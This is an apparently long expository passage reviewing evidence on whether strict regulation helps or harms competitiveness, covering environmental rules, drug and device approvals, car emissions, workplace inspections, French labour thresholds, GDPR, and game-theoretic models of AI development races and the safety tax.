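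Cohen and Tubb call their findings "consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis", in which strict but flexible rules lead to innovation and make a country more competitive over time. The findings are also consistent with several explanations that involve no innovation. As the ten-plant example showed, a country's average productivity can rise because its worst plants close. Causation can also run the other way, since countries whose economies are doing well can more easily adopt strict rules. This is harder to rule out in a country-level study, which usually has no comparison as close as the spared factory next door.

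Unlike studies that follow only the regulated firms, country-level studies can capture gains that go to others, such as the Scandinavian companies that sold bleaching equipment to pulp mills. If a country's gains came from such suppliers, the strong version could be true for the country but false for the firms that bear the cost.

Positive results can also be more common among country-level estimates than firm-level ones and still be a minority of both. Suppose that 10% of firm-level estimates and 20% of country-level estimates are significantly positive. Positive results are then twice as likely for countries, but 80% of country-level estimates still show no significant gain. To support the strong version of the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the average effect on countries is positive and that innovation, rather than the closure of weak plants, caused it.

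The many insignificant results don't prove that regulation is harmless, because poor data can hide a real effect, as in the early trade studies. The average publication supplied about 20 of the 2,000 estimates, often presumably from the same data, so they can't be counted as separate tests. Still, a large universal gain or loss is unlikely, because either would have produced many more significant results in the same direction.

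### Green innovation and the narrow version

*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a much more positive conclusion from 58 papers. It reports that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation and that this confirms "the overall Porter hypothesis". But it pooled only results on innovation, so it supports the weak version and cannot test the strong one. Cohen and Tubb pooled results on productivity and competitiveness, so the two analyses don't contradict each other.

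Zhang and colleagues also say they validated the narrow version, under which flexible rules cause more innovation than prescriptive ones. Yet they found that command-and-control regulation, which orders firms to meet set requirements, produced green innovation most consistently and effectively. This appears to be evidence against the narrow version, since voluntary measures were the most flexible type. One possible explanation is that mandatory rules are usually stricter than voluntary ones, so stringency may matter more than flexibility. A proper test of the narrow version would need to compare flexible and prescriptive rules that are equally strict.

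The natural experiments have the same limitation. The European carbon market was flexible and did firms little harm, while the American and Chinese rules were often prescriptive and made firms less productive. Porter would have predicted this, but the European rule was also cheap to comply with, so the difference can't be attributed to flexibility alone.

A broader review, *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, covers 1,035 publications from 1993 to 2025. It reports consistent support for the weak and narrow versions, while support for the strong version is mixed and depends on the circumstances. It also finds that flexible, market-based rules work best for both firms and the environment, which is hard to reconcile with the result on command-and-control rules. Its finding on the weak version is more convincing because Calel and Dechezleprêtre found the same thing by comparing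 closely matched firms.

### What publication bias could do

Counts of published results are reliable only if researchers publish whatever they find. Publication bias arises when some results are more likely to be published than others, for instance because journals prefer clear findings or researchers abandon projects when they find nothing.

Suppose that a type of rule has no effect on productivity and 400 teams study it. At the usual significance level, which allows false positives 5% of the time, about 10 teams will find a significant gain, 10 a significant loss and 380 no significant effect. If all 10 gains are published but only a tenth of the other results are, a reader will find 10 gains, 1 loss and 38 insignificant results. Counting only the significant results would then show ten gains for every loss, even though the rule has no effect.

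Researchers can look for this bias by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. Estimates from small studies vary more by chance, but without bias they should fall evenly on both sides of the true effect. If small studies report larger gains than big ones, the small studies that found losses are probably missing. A common test uses this equation:

estimateⱼ = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)ⱼ + errorⱼ

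The standard error measures how imprecise study j is. If b₁ is clearly different from zero, published results vary with precision, which suggests bias. b₀ is the expected effect in a perfectly precise study, so it serves as a corrected average. The test can mislead if small studies differ for a legitimate reason, such as examining stricter rules.

Publication bias could favour either side. Editors might reject a reported gain as implausible because most economists expect a loss, or they might publish it because it is surprising. A large share of the estimates that Cohen and Tubb collected are statistically insignificant, which is somewhat reassuring because it means that many null results on competitiveness do get published, even if only as one line in a paper with a more striking finding elsewhere.

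The count of 1,035 publications deserves more caution. More than 82% of them appeared in the last seven years the review covers, as research shifted from the costs of regulation to green innovation and sustainable competitiveness. Researchers who set out to explain how regulation promotes innovation may be less inclined to publish a study in which it doesn't. If the papers share this bias, their number doesn't make their conclusions more likely to be right.

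## Rules on cars, drugs, workplaces and personal data

Most of the environmental rules that economists have studied govern how a factory makes something. Rules on drugs, cars and personal data govern what a firm may sell, so they can impose burdens that don't show up in studies of factories. A drug company loses time as well as money while it waits for a regulator's approval. The developer of a phone app may need a lawyer no matter how few users the app has. A carmaker has to meet the standards of each market it sells in, wherever its factories are. Safety constraints on AI models can impose similar burdens, which researchers have been measuring for much longer in these older industries.

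### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was safe. That year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that the drug worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how this requirement affected the number of new drugs. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new chemical compound from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with the size of the drug market, then projected that relationship past 1962. The projection showed no such fall, so he attributed the decline to the new law.

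According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), the study also found that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug and did not make ineffective drugs less common. Peltzman estimated the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. If he was right, even the weak version of the Porter hypothesis failed here, because a law requiring drugs to be effective reduced the number of effective drugs.

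Economists have argued about this conclusion since McGuire, Nelson and Spavins responded to it in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. A gradual loss of scientific opportunities can't explain well why the number of new drugs fell so suddenly, from 44 a year in 1959–62 to 17 in 1963–66, but the shock of thalidomide could. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Drug research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was smaller in Britain, which suggests that the American law caused part of the decline in the United States. Counts of new drugs also give a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation on an older medicine.

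The law applied to every drug on the American market, so American companies had no special handicap at home, but they had one abroad because they could not export a drug from the United States until the FDA had approved it. A factory in another country could supply the drug as soon as the local regulator agreed. American companies increasingly introduced new drugs in foreign countries first and built factories there, a shift that resembles the pollution haven effect. Large companies could do this more easily than small ones. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that as regulation raised the cost and risk of research, innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms.

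Approval rules can also protect companies that have already met them from competition. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the effects of the United States making it easier to sell generic drugs (copies of existing medicines) in 2017. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper estimates that the extra competition discouraged innovation, but that consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation.

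### The first device of its kind

The effect of an approval rule on the leading firm is clearer in medical devices. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the FDA's approval process than the devices that followed it, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. According to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), the sample included 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007.

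Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. The leader may also lose part of its lead. Suppose a company applies for approval a year before its closest rival. If both wait 21 months, the company has the market to itself for a year. If the company waits 28 months and the rival waits 21, that period shrinks to five months. Delays in releasing AI models could shorten a developer's lead in the same way.

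Stern found that a device's approval time had little to do with how new the technology was. Approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. In an earlier version of the research, from 2014, formal guidance cut later applicants' approval times by about 40%. The first applicant apparently waits while officials work out what evidence to ask for, and its competitors then benefit from the answer. Similarly, in Mohr's model, nobody wants to be the first to learn a new technology. Stern's findings suggest that a regulator can shorten the first applicant's wait without making the tests easier, by deciding on them before the application arrives.

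Small firms were less likely than large ones to introduce the first device of a kind, as one would expect if they find it harder to pay for the delay. Rogers (2023) found compatible evidence in *Regulating the Innovators*, which studies what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not others. Firms developed more and better technologies of the types with relaxed rules, and the increase was largest among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. More firms entered, and medical procedures that used the devices became cheaper. These results count against the idea that strict approval rules stimulate innovation, although they concern devices that the FDA already understood.

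Delay also uses up patent protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, explains that a patent's term starts when the inventor files for it, so every extra month of assessment leaves less time to sell the device without imitators. If a device reaches the market eight years after its maker files for a 20-year patent, it has 12 protected years left, and another year of assessment takes away about 8% of them. The EU extends protection for medicines to make up for such delays, but not for devices. The review describes one model which estimates that a three-year extension for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the European market by about 13%. Firms that only copy older devices have no patent protection to lose, so this loss also falls on innovators.

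Testing has a commercial benefit too, because doctors and patients are more willing to use a device when they know how well it works. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the EU, which required less testing, to weigh this benefit against the delay it causes. In their model, American requirements were close to the level that maximizes the combined gain to buyers and sellers, and the EU could have gained from more testing. This is a good argument for strict testing, but it doesn't show that device makers gained, because the combined gain includes the benefit to patients.

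### American emission standards

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by 1975, and to cut nitrogen oxides by the same proportion by 1976. Nobody had technology that could do this. The law let companies choose how to meet the limits, which is one of the principles Porter later proposed. It gave them less certainty than he would have liked, because carmakers fought the deadlines and Congress eventually postponed them to 1980 and 1981.

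*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, by Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), examines how companies responded. The researchers searched American patents from 1970 to 1998 and identified 2,098 for technology that controls car emissions. A 2007 version of the paper gives the equation, which in simplified form is:

log(expected patents)ᵢₜ = β_T × (cost of emission equipment per car)ₜ₋₁ + γ × (other influences)ᵢₜ + αᵢ

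Here αᵢ is a fixed effect for each firm, and the cost of the equipment measures stringency. The coefficient β_T can differ in each of seven periods, so the researchers could see whether firms responded more strongly when the government was demanding new technology.

Patents rose with the cost of compliance in 1970–73 and again in 1990–93, when Congress was tightening the standards beyond what existing technology could achieve. The effect was stronger in the 1970s, when Congress demanded more. Between those periods, regulators mostly delayed the standards or left them unchanged, and firms filed fewer than fifty of these patents a year from the late 1970s to the late 1980s. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded to the stricter standards. This is good evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, but the standards bound every firm in the market, so the study has no exempt firms to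 compare them with.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether American firms became more inventive than foreign ones. They adjusted the patents of General Motors, Ford and four American suppliers for those that foreign firms filed in the same years. American firms were ahead only in the early 1970s. By the 1990s the rules no longer gave them any detectable lead.

The 2007 version, which had "competitiveness" in its title, presented this as partial support for the Porter hypothesis. The published version sensibly left that word out, because patents don't measure sales. In the same period, Japanese carmakers took a growing share of the American market. One of them, Honda, met the 1975 standard with a redesigned engine, while most of its competitors added a catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine.

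Emission standards don't easily explain why American carmakers lost customers. The equipment to cut emissions by 90% cost about $746 a car, but Honda had to meet the same limits on every car it sold in the United States. *International Competitiveness and the Auto Industry* (2017), by the ICCT, a clean-transport research organisation, distinguishes rules on manufacturing from rules on a country's vehicle market. A rule on manufacturing can make it cheaper to produce abroad and export the goods back, but a rule on the market gives a carmaker no reason to move its factory, because a car made in Mexico has to meet the same standard as one made in Michigan.

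### The California effect

A product rule can also spread beyond the place that adopted it. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California is too large a market for carmakers to abandon, so they build cars that meet its standards. Once they have paid for the engineering, they have less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere and some reason to support it, because it burdens competitors that have not yet complied.

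Carmakers will sell the stricter design everywhere without further laws only if that costs less than making two designs. Let c be the extra cost of the strict design per car, q the number of cars the firm sells in places with laxer rules, and F the yearly cost of maintaining a second design. The firm will sell the strict design everywhere if:

c × q < F

Suppose a firm sells a million cars a year outside the market with the strict rule, and maintaining a second design for those cars would cost $50 million a year. If the strict design costs $20 more per car, using it everywhere adds only $20 million a year, so the firm drops the second design. At $746 more per car, the added cost would be $746 million, so the firm keeps both. Market size alone can therefore spread a cheap rule, but an expensive one spreads only if other governments adopt it too. Catalytic converters, for example, became standard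 across Western Europe only after European law effectively required them in the early 1990s.

Other governments in the United States quickly copied California. In Lee and colleagues' history, California issued emission standards in 1966 and the federal government set its own for 1968 cars. California tightened its law in 1988 and Congress followed in 1990. California adopted its next programme in 1998, and the EPA finished similar federal standards a year later. In the late 1990s carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars than federal law required. In return, the EPA offered them stable rules and brought the federal and Californian standards closer together. The carmakers evidently preferred one strict standard to several different ones.

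The California effect weakens the race argument because it can turn a one-sided constraint into a shared one within a few years. But it only works if rivals want to enter the regulated market, and a one-sided rule on production would not have the same effect. Lee and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that concluded the Porter hypothesis is feasible only for countries with large home markets and influence over international rules.

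### Electric cars and Tesla

In 1990 California went further and required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold in the state be emission-free by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. In practice, this meant electric cars. General Motors leased out about a thousand electric EV1s, then withdrew the model. In 1996 the state dropped the targets for the early years, and it later weakened the others. In its first decade, the mandate did little to change the carmakers it targeted.

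Tesla, a later entrant founded in California in 2003, gained much more. California gives carmakers credits for the emission-free cars they sell, and a company with too few can buy them from one with a surplus. Tesla sold only electric cars, so it had credits to spare. For the first quarter of 2013, it reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, and $68 million in revenue from these credits. In 2020, its first profitable full year, it earned $721 million and received about $1.6 billion for credits under various governments' rules. Without the credits, it would have lost money in both periods.

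Abiri's claim that environmental standards created Tesla is therefore partly right. The mandate gave Tesla money when it badly needed it, but so did a $465 million federal loan and tax credits for its customers. Tesla also relied on lithium-ion batteries, which other companies had developed for cameras and laptops. The claim is weaker for BYD, the Chinese carmaker Abiri also mentions. BYD began by making phone batteries and sold its first plug-in car in 2008, about nine years before China adopted a similar credit rule.

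The case is also poor evidence that strict rules help the firms they burden, because established carmakers bought the credits from Tesla. The mandate helped the American car industry as a whole by supporting a new competitor to General Motors and Ford. That offers little encouragement to an AI developer that expects to be in General Motors' position.

### Random safety inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some of the dangerous workplaces it inspected. Inspectors usually visit firms that have just had an accident, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected firms makes inspections appear linked to danger. To avoid this problem, the economist David Levine and his colleagues Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected firms of similar size in the same industry and region.

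Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, described the results to a congressional committee. Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The firms were also about as likely to survive, since 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed by 2006. The estimated effects on business were small:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
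|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The employment figures rule out all but a very small loss of jobs, but those for sales are compatible with an 8% fall, which many firms would find serious.

A random inspection is a small-scale one-sided constraint, because it makes one firm fix its hazards while a rival may leave them alone. Inspected firms showed no sign of losing business to such rivals. One likely reason is that an employer already bears part of the cost of an injury, whereas most of the harm from a factory's smoke falls on its neighbours. Firms in the sample had compensation costs of about $25,000 a year, so a 26% reduction would save about $33,000 over five years. Levine raises this to between $98,000 and $197,000 by including indirect costs such as lost production, but those estimates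 rest on an insurer's survey of executives. The study did not measure what firms spent to comply, so it is unknown whether the savings exceeded that spending.

The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study rated the evidence as moderate. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have its list of candidates, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves. The three researchers later studied a larger federal programme that used a true lottery. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that across 13,251 workplaces, selection for an inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Selection had no significant effect on any business outcome.

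That 3% is probably too low, because inspectors never visited a fifth of the workplaces on their list and visited about a quarter of those not on it within the next three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

Both studies measure the effect of enforcing rules that all the firms already had to follow. They are strong evidence that inspectors can make workplaces safer without driving firms out of business, but they don't show what the rules themselves cost.

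### The fiftieth employee

French labour law offers a better test of what the rules cost, because many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. As a result, France has unusually many firms just below the threshold.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) estimates that the extra duties are equivalent to a tax of about 2.6% on profit, which applies to all of a firm's profit once the firm reaches 50 employees. If each employee brings in €10,000 of profit, a firm that grows from 49 to 50 employees gains €10,000 but loses 2.6% of €500,000, or €13,000, so it is better off staying at 49. A firm that grows from 200 to 201 employees already has the duties, so it keeps €9,740 of the additional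 €10,000.

Innovation helps a firm to grow, so a firm that doesn't want to grow has less reason to innovate. The researchers found a sharp fall in the share of innovative firms just below the threshold. When demand in a firm's export markets rose for reasons outside its control, the firm usually innovated more, but this response was much weaker among firms with just under 50 employees. In their model, the rules reduce total innovation in France by about 5.7%, enough to lower yearly economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from larger firms, which also invest less because the duties reduce the return on growth.

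The harm was confined to small improvements. Aghion and colleagues found no negative effect on radical innovation, measured by how often later patents cited an invention and how novel its description was. A firm may not want to cross the threshold for a minor gain, but it will for a large one. Lawmakers often exempt small firms to spare them the burden of a rule, but the French evidence shows that such an exemption can discourage firms just below the threshold from making small improvements. A duty that increased gradually with size would give firms less reason to stop at 49 employees.

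### Apps that left or never arrived

The GDPR, the European privacy law that Vance cited as a warning, took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, so on paper it constrains European and foreign competitors alike. A regulator can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

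Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They start from a simple model of a developer's decision. Let r be the revenue the developer expects from an app, C₀ the cost of developing it before the law and C₁ the higher cost afterwards, and Δ the revenue lost because the law restricts the use of data for advertising. The developer launches the app under these conditions:

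before the law: r > C₀

after the law: r − Δ > C₁

If an app costs $10,000 to develop, and the law adds $2,000 in costs and reduces revenue by $1,000, the developer must expect revenue above $13,000 before that reduction, instead of $10,000. An app already in the store stays if its future revenue exceeds the cost of making it comply, because its developer has already paid to create it.

The data included 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, and that number fell by about a third within a year. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. Janßen and colleagues thought the loss of new apps mattered more, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so the law would also deter some that would have become popular. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Their model implies that the law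 will eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32% and developers' total revenue by about 31%.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the apps that disappeared. In late 2017 Google announced that it would start deleting the outdated apps it had let accumulate for a decade. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop that year. These are strong reasons to doubt that the GDPR drove out a third of apps.

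Google's purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, since Janßen and colleagues found that new apps fell by half in Apple's store too. But the decline began in the second half of 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, which the EU had passed in 2016, or the market may have been maturing after years of growth. Researchers can't tell whether the law caused the fall without comparing it with an app store that the law didn't reach.

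Survey evidence suggests a smaller effect. Janßen and colleagues asked 650 German developers about the GDPR in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one that was ready. The survey did not include developers who had already left the business, so the true figures may be higher. The GDPR probably did reduce the supply of new apps, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

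### Why large suppliers gained

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, have firmer evidence about who gained and lost under the GDPR. Websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and most of these suppliers handle personal data. Throughout 2018 the researchers visited more than 27,000 websites with software that recorded each site's suppliers, while appearing to be a user in France. They could therefore see changes within days of the law taking effect. A 2022 version of the paper gives these figures, relative to the period before the law:

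| | Use, one week after | Use, end of 2018 | Concentration, one week after | Concentration, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | −15% | Back to earlier level | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Concentration, the extent to which a few large suppliers dominate the market, rose because websites mostly kept the leading suppliers and dropped smaller ones. Google and Facebook gained the most relative to their competitors. A website may keep a large supplier because its product is better, or because it seems more likely to obey the law, which would reduce the website's legal risk. A large company can therefore benefit from a rule that applies equally to its competitors.

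Compliance costs also favour large firms when they are fixed, that is, when they don't grow with sales. A $50,000 legal review takes 10% of the revenue of a firm that brings in $500,000, but only 0.001% of the revenue of one that brings in $5 billion. The American drug law and the FDA's device approvals imposed large costs before a firm had sold anything, and in both industries innovation shifted towards firms that could afford to wait. This supports Vance's complaint that regulation protects incumbents.

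Websites with a small share of European users cut more suppliers than websites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company that earns $1 billion, of which $10 million comes from Europe, could face a fine of $40 million, or four times its European revenue, which gives it a strong reason to comply very cautiously or leave Europe.

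The rebound by the end of 2018 may have happened because websites learned to comply at little cost, or because they noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million. Use of these suppliers had also been growing for years, so it would have risen again in any case. The study therefore shows what happened when firms expected enforcement, but it can't show what sustained enforcement would have cost them. Suppliers of privacy tools did gain, as websites' use of them more than doubled.

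### The Brussels effect and Europe's technology gap

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended Vogel's idea to the EU in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*. She argued that the EU can set rules for the whole world when its market is too large for companies to leave, its regulators are capable and strict, and its rules protect consumers, who can't easily move to another jurisdiction. As in the car example, companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to treat European customers differently.

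Personal data meet that last condition only in part. A website can detect where a visitor is and apply stricter settings only to Europeans, or block them. Yet some companies changed how they treated everyone. Johnson and colleagues cite a separate study that used data on visitors from the United States, whom the law did not protect, and also found that the market became more concentrated. The law also became a model for privacy rules in Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states. European firms that already complied therefore had less to do when those places adopted their own rules, but so did the American companies that had stayed in Europe.

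If strict rules spread so widely and bind foreign firms too, they are a poor explanation for why Europe has so few large technology companies. Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) attributes the gap mainly to other causes. European start-ups face different laws and languages in each country, and they have less access to venture capital. European bankruptcy law punishes failed founders more harshly than American law does, and Europe has done less to attract skilled immigrants.

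The timing supports Bradford, because Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets years before the GDPR took effect. But the GDPR could still have widened the gap between European and American firms. Johnson and colleagues cite research finding that venture investment in European technology firms was lower after the GDPR than it would otherwise have been. A fixed compliance cost is harder to bear for a young European company that already struggles to raise money than for an American competitor with the same product and more capital, even though the law treats them equally.

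## Models of AI races, 2016 to 2026

The race argument often concerns a competition in which the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful AI system takes most of the reward. Companies that sell drugs, cars or apps, by contrast, can lose ground one year and regain it the next. Nobody has yet finished a winner-takes-most AI race, so researchers study it with mathematical models. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but they do not measure what safety costs a real developer or what a real lead is worth.

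### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the model that most later work starts from. It began as a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

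score = c − s

The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is 2 and a rule makes one of two teams take full precautions while the other takes none, the safe team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. If μ is 10, it wins about 40% of the time. A rule that required full precautions from both teams would take one point from each score, so each team would still win half the time.

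Without a rule, each team chooses its own level of safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

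se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Each additional team therefore lowers safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own carelessness. Knowledge of capabilities also changes the risk. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
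| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows every other team's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a leader just ahead of its closest rival takes almost none.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 8, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 1.6%.

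### When careless developers are faster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) models a race of many rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety procedures, which cost money, or ignores them and works s times as fast. The developers share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always ignores safety has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out its gains.

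Suppose that careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, that p is 60%, and that the prize is worth 100 over the time a safe developer needs to win it. If the prize is large enough for the other costs and benefits not to matter, the expected payoffs over that time are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | 60 | 30 |

Two careless developers each have an expected payoff of 30 because they split the prize, finish 1.5 times as fast and keep their winnings only 40% of the time. Both would be better off if both were safe, but each gains by being careless, as in the earlier game between two firms that could invest in quality. A rule that bound only one developer to be safe would leave that developer with nothing.

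Han and colleagues then imagined a population of developers who tend to imitate whoever earns more. They derived two thresholds for the early stage of a technology, when the prize is close:

safety is better for developers as a group if p > 1 − 1/s

safety spreads without a rule if p > 1 − 1/(3s)

A rule that enforces safety helps only when the risk lies between the two thresholds. When the risk is lower, the rule is too strict, and when it is higher, developers choose safety without the rule.

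| Speed of careless developers (safe = 1) | Rule goes too far if the risk is | Rule helps if the risk is | Rule is unnecessary if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Below 9% | 9% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 1.5 | Below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 2 | Below 50% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 3 | Below 67% | 67% to 89% | Above 89% |

At a speed of 1.5 and a risk of 20%, for instance, two careless developers expect 60 each, and a rule that made both safe would reduce this to 50. As the number of developers grows beyond two, the upper threshold rises until there is no range in which a rule is unnecessary, because a single careless developer can win the race.

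The lower threshold is a poor guide for a regulator because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the developers' average payoff. They found the same thresholds when developers share the damage from a disaster, but they don't count harm to anyone outside the race. Few governments would accept a 20% risk of a serious disaster to make developers richer.

The upper threshold depends on another questionable assumption, that a safe developer never wins the prize against a careless rival, even when a disaster wipes out that rival's gains. If the safe developer could finish the race and collect the prize in those cases, its expected payoff against a careless rival would be 60, twice what it would get by being careless too. At a speed of 1.5, the risk above which safety spreads without a rule would then fall from 78% to about 54%.

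Two follow-up papers modelled ways to avoid overregulation. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), safe developers could slow down careless ones, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them, or speed up other safe ones by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment could suppress risk-taking even where the risk was low, but rewards did not. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers chose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and only those who signed and then broke it were punished. In the simulations, developers mostly signed or acted safely when the risk was high and did not sign when it was low, so the regulator did not need to know the risk in advance. Many signatories acted safely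 only if their rival had also signed, which kept them from being constrained when their rival was not.

### Computing power and the cost of safety

Researchers often call the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer the alignment tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call it the safety tax and let its size vary. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

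performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing. The most important number is θ. If it is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe. If it is zero or negative, the alignment tax is small or absent. Jensen and colleagues suggest this may happen where only safe products perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars.

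A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If safety work reduces a developer's performance to 8 while its only rival's is 10, the safer developer still wins 44% of the time. In Han's model, the slower developer would get nothing.

The researchers found that more expensive computing makes a race between identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples its computing for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles, while its safety doubles if θ is 0, stays the same if θ is 1 and halves if θ is 2. Cheaper computing therefore makes the race more dangerous only when safety becomes much harder to achieve as systems improve.

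Jensen and colleagues also asked whether a government should subsidise the most careful developer. A very large subsidy to any single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy to a careful developer can make a disaster more likely, since a less careful rival may neglect safety to keep up. They could not prove these results mathematically, so they checked them by computer for many combinations of values.

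### When a disaster hurts every developer

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

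They found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical number. Above it, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because firms can use them for safety as well as speed.

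Firms in a race may want a shared rule because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety, and they may ask for one when they could not safely slow down alone. This is a possible answer to Palmer and Simpson's question about why firms so seldom ask for regulation if it helps them.

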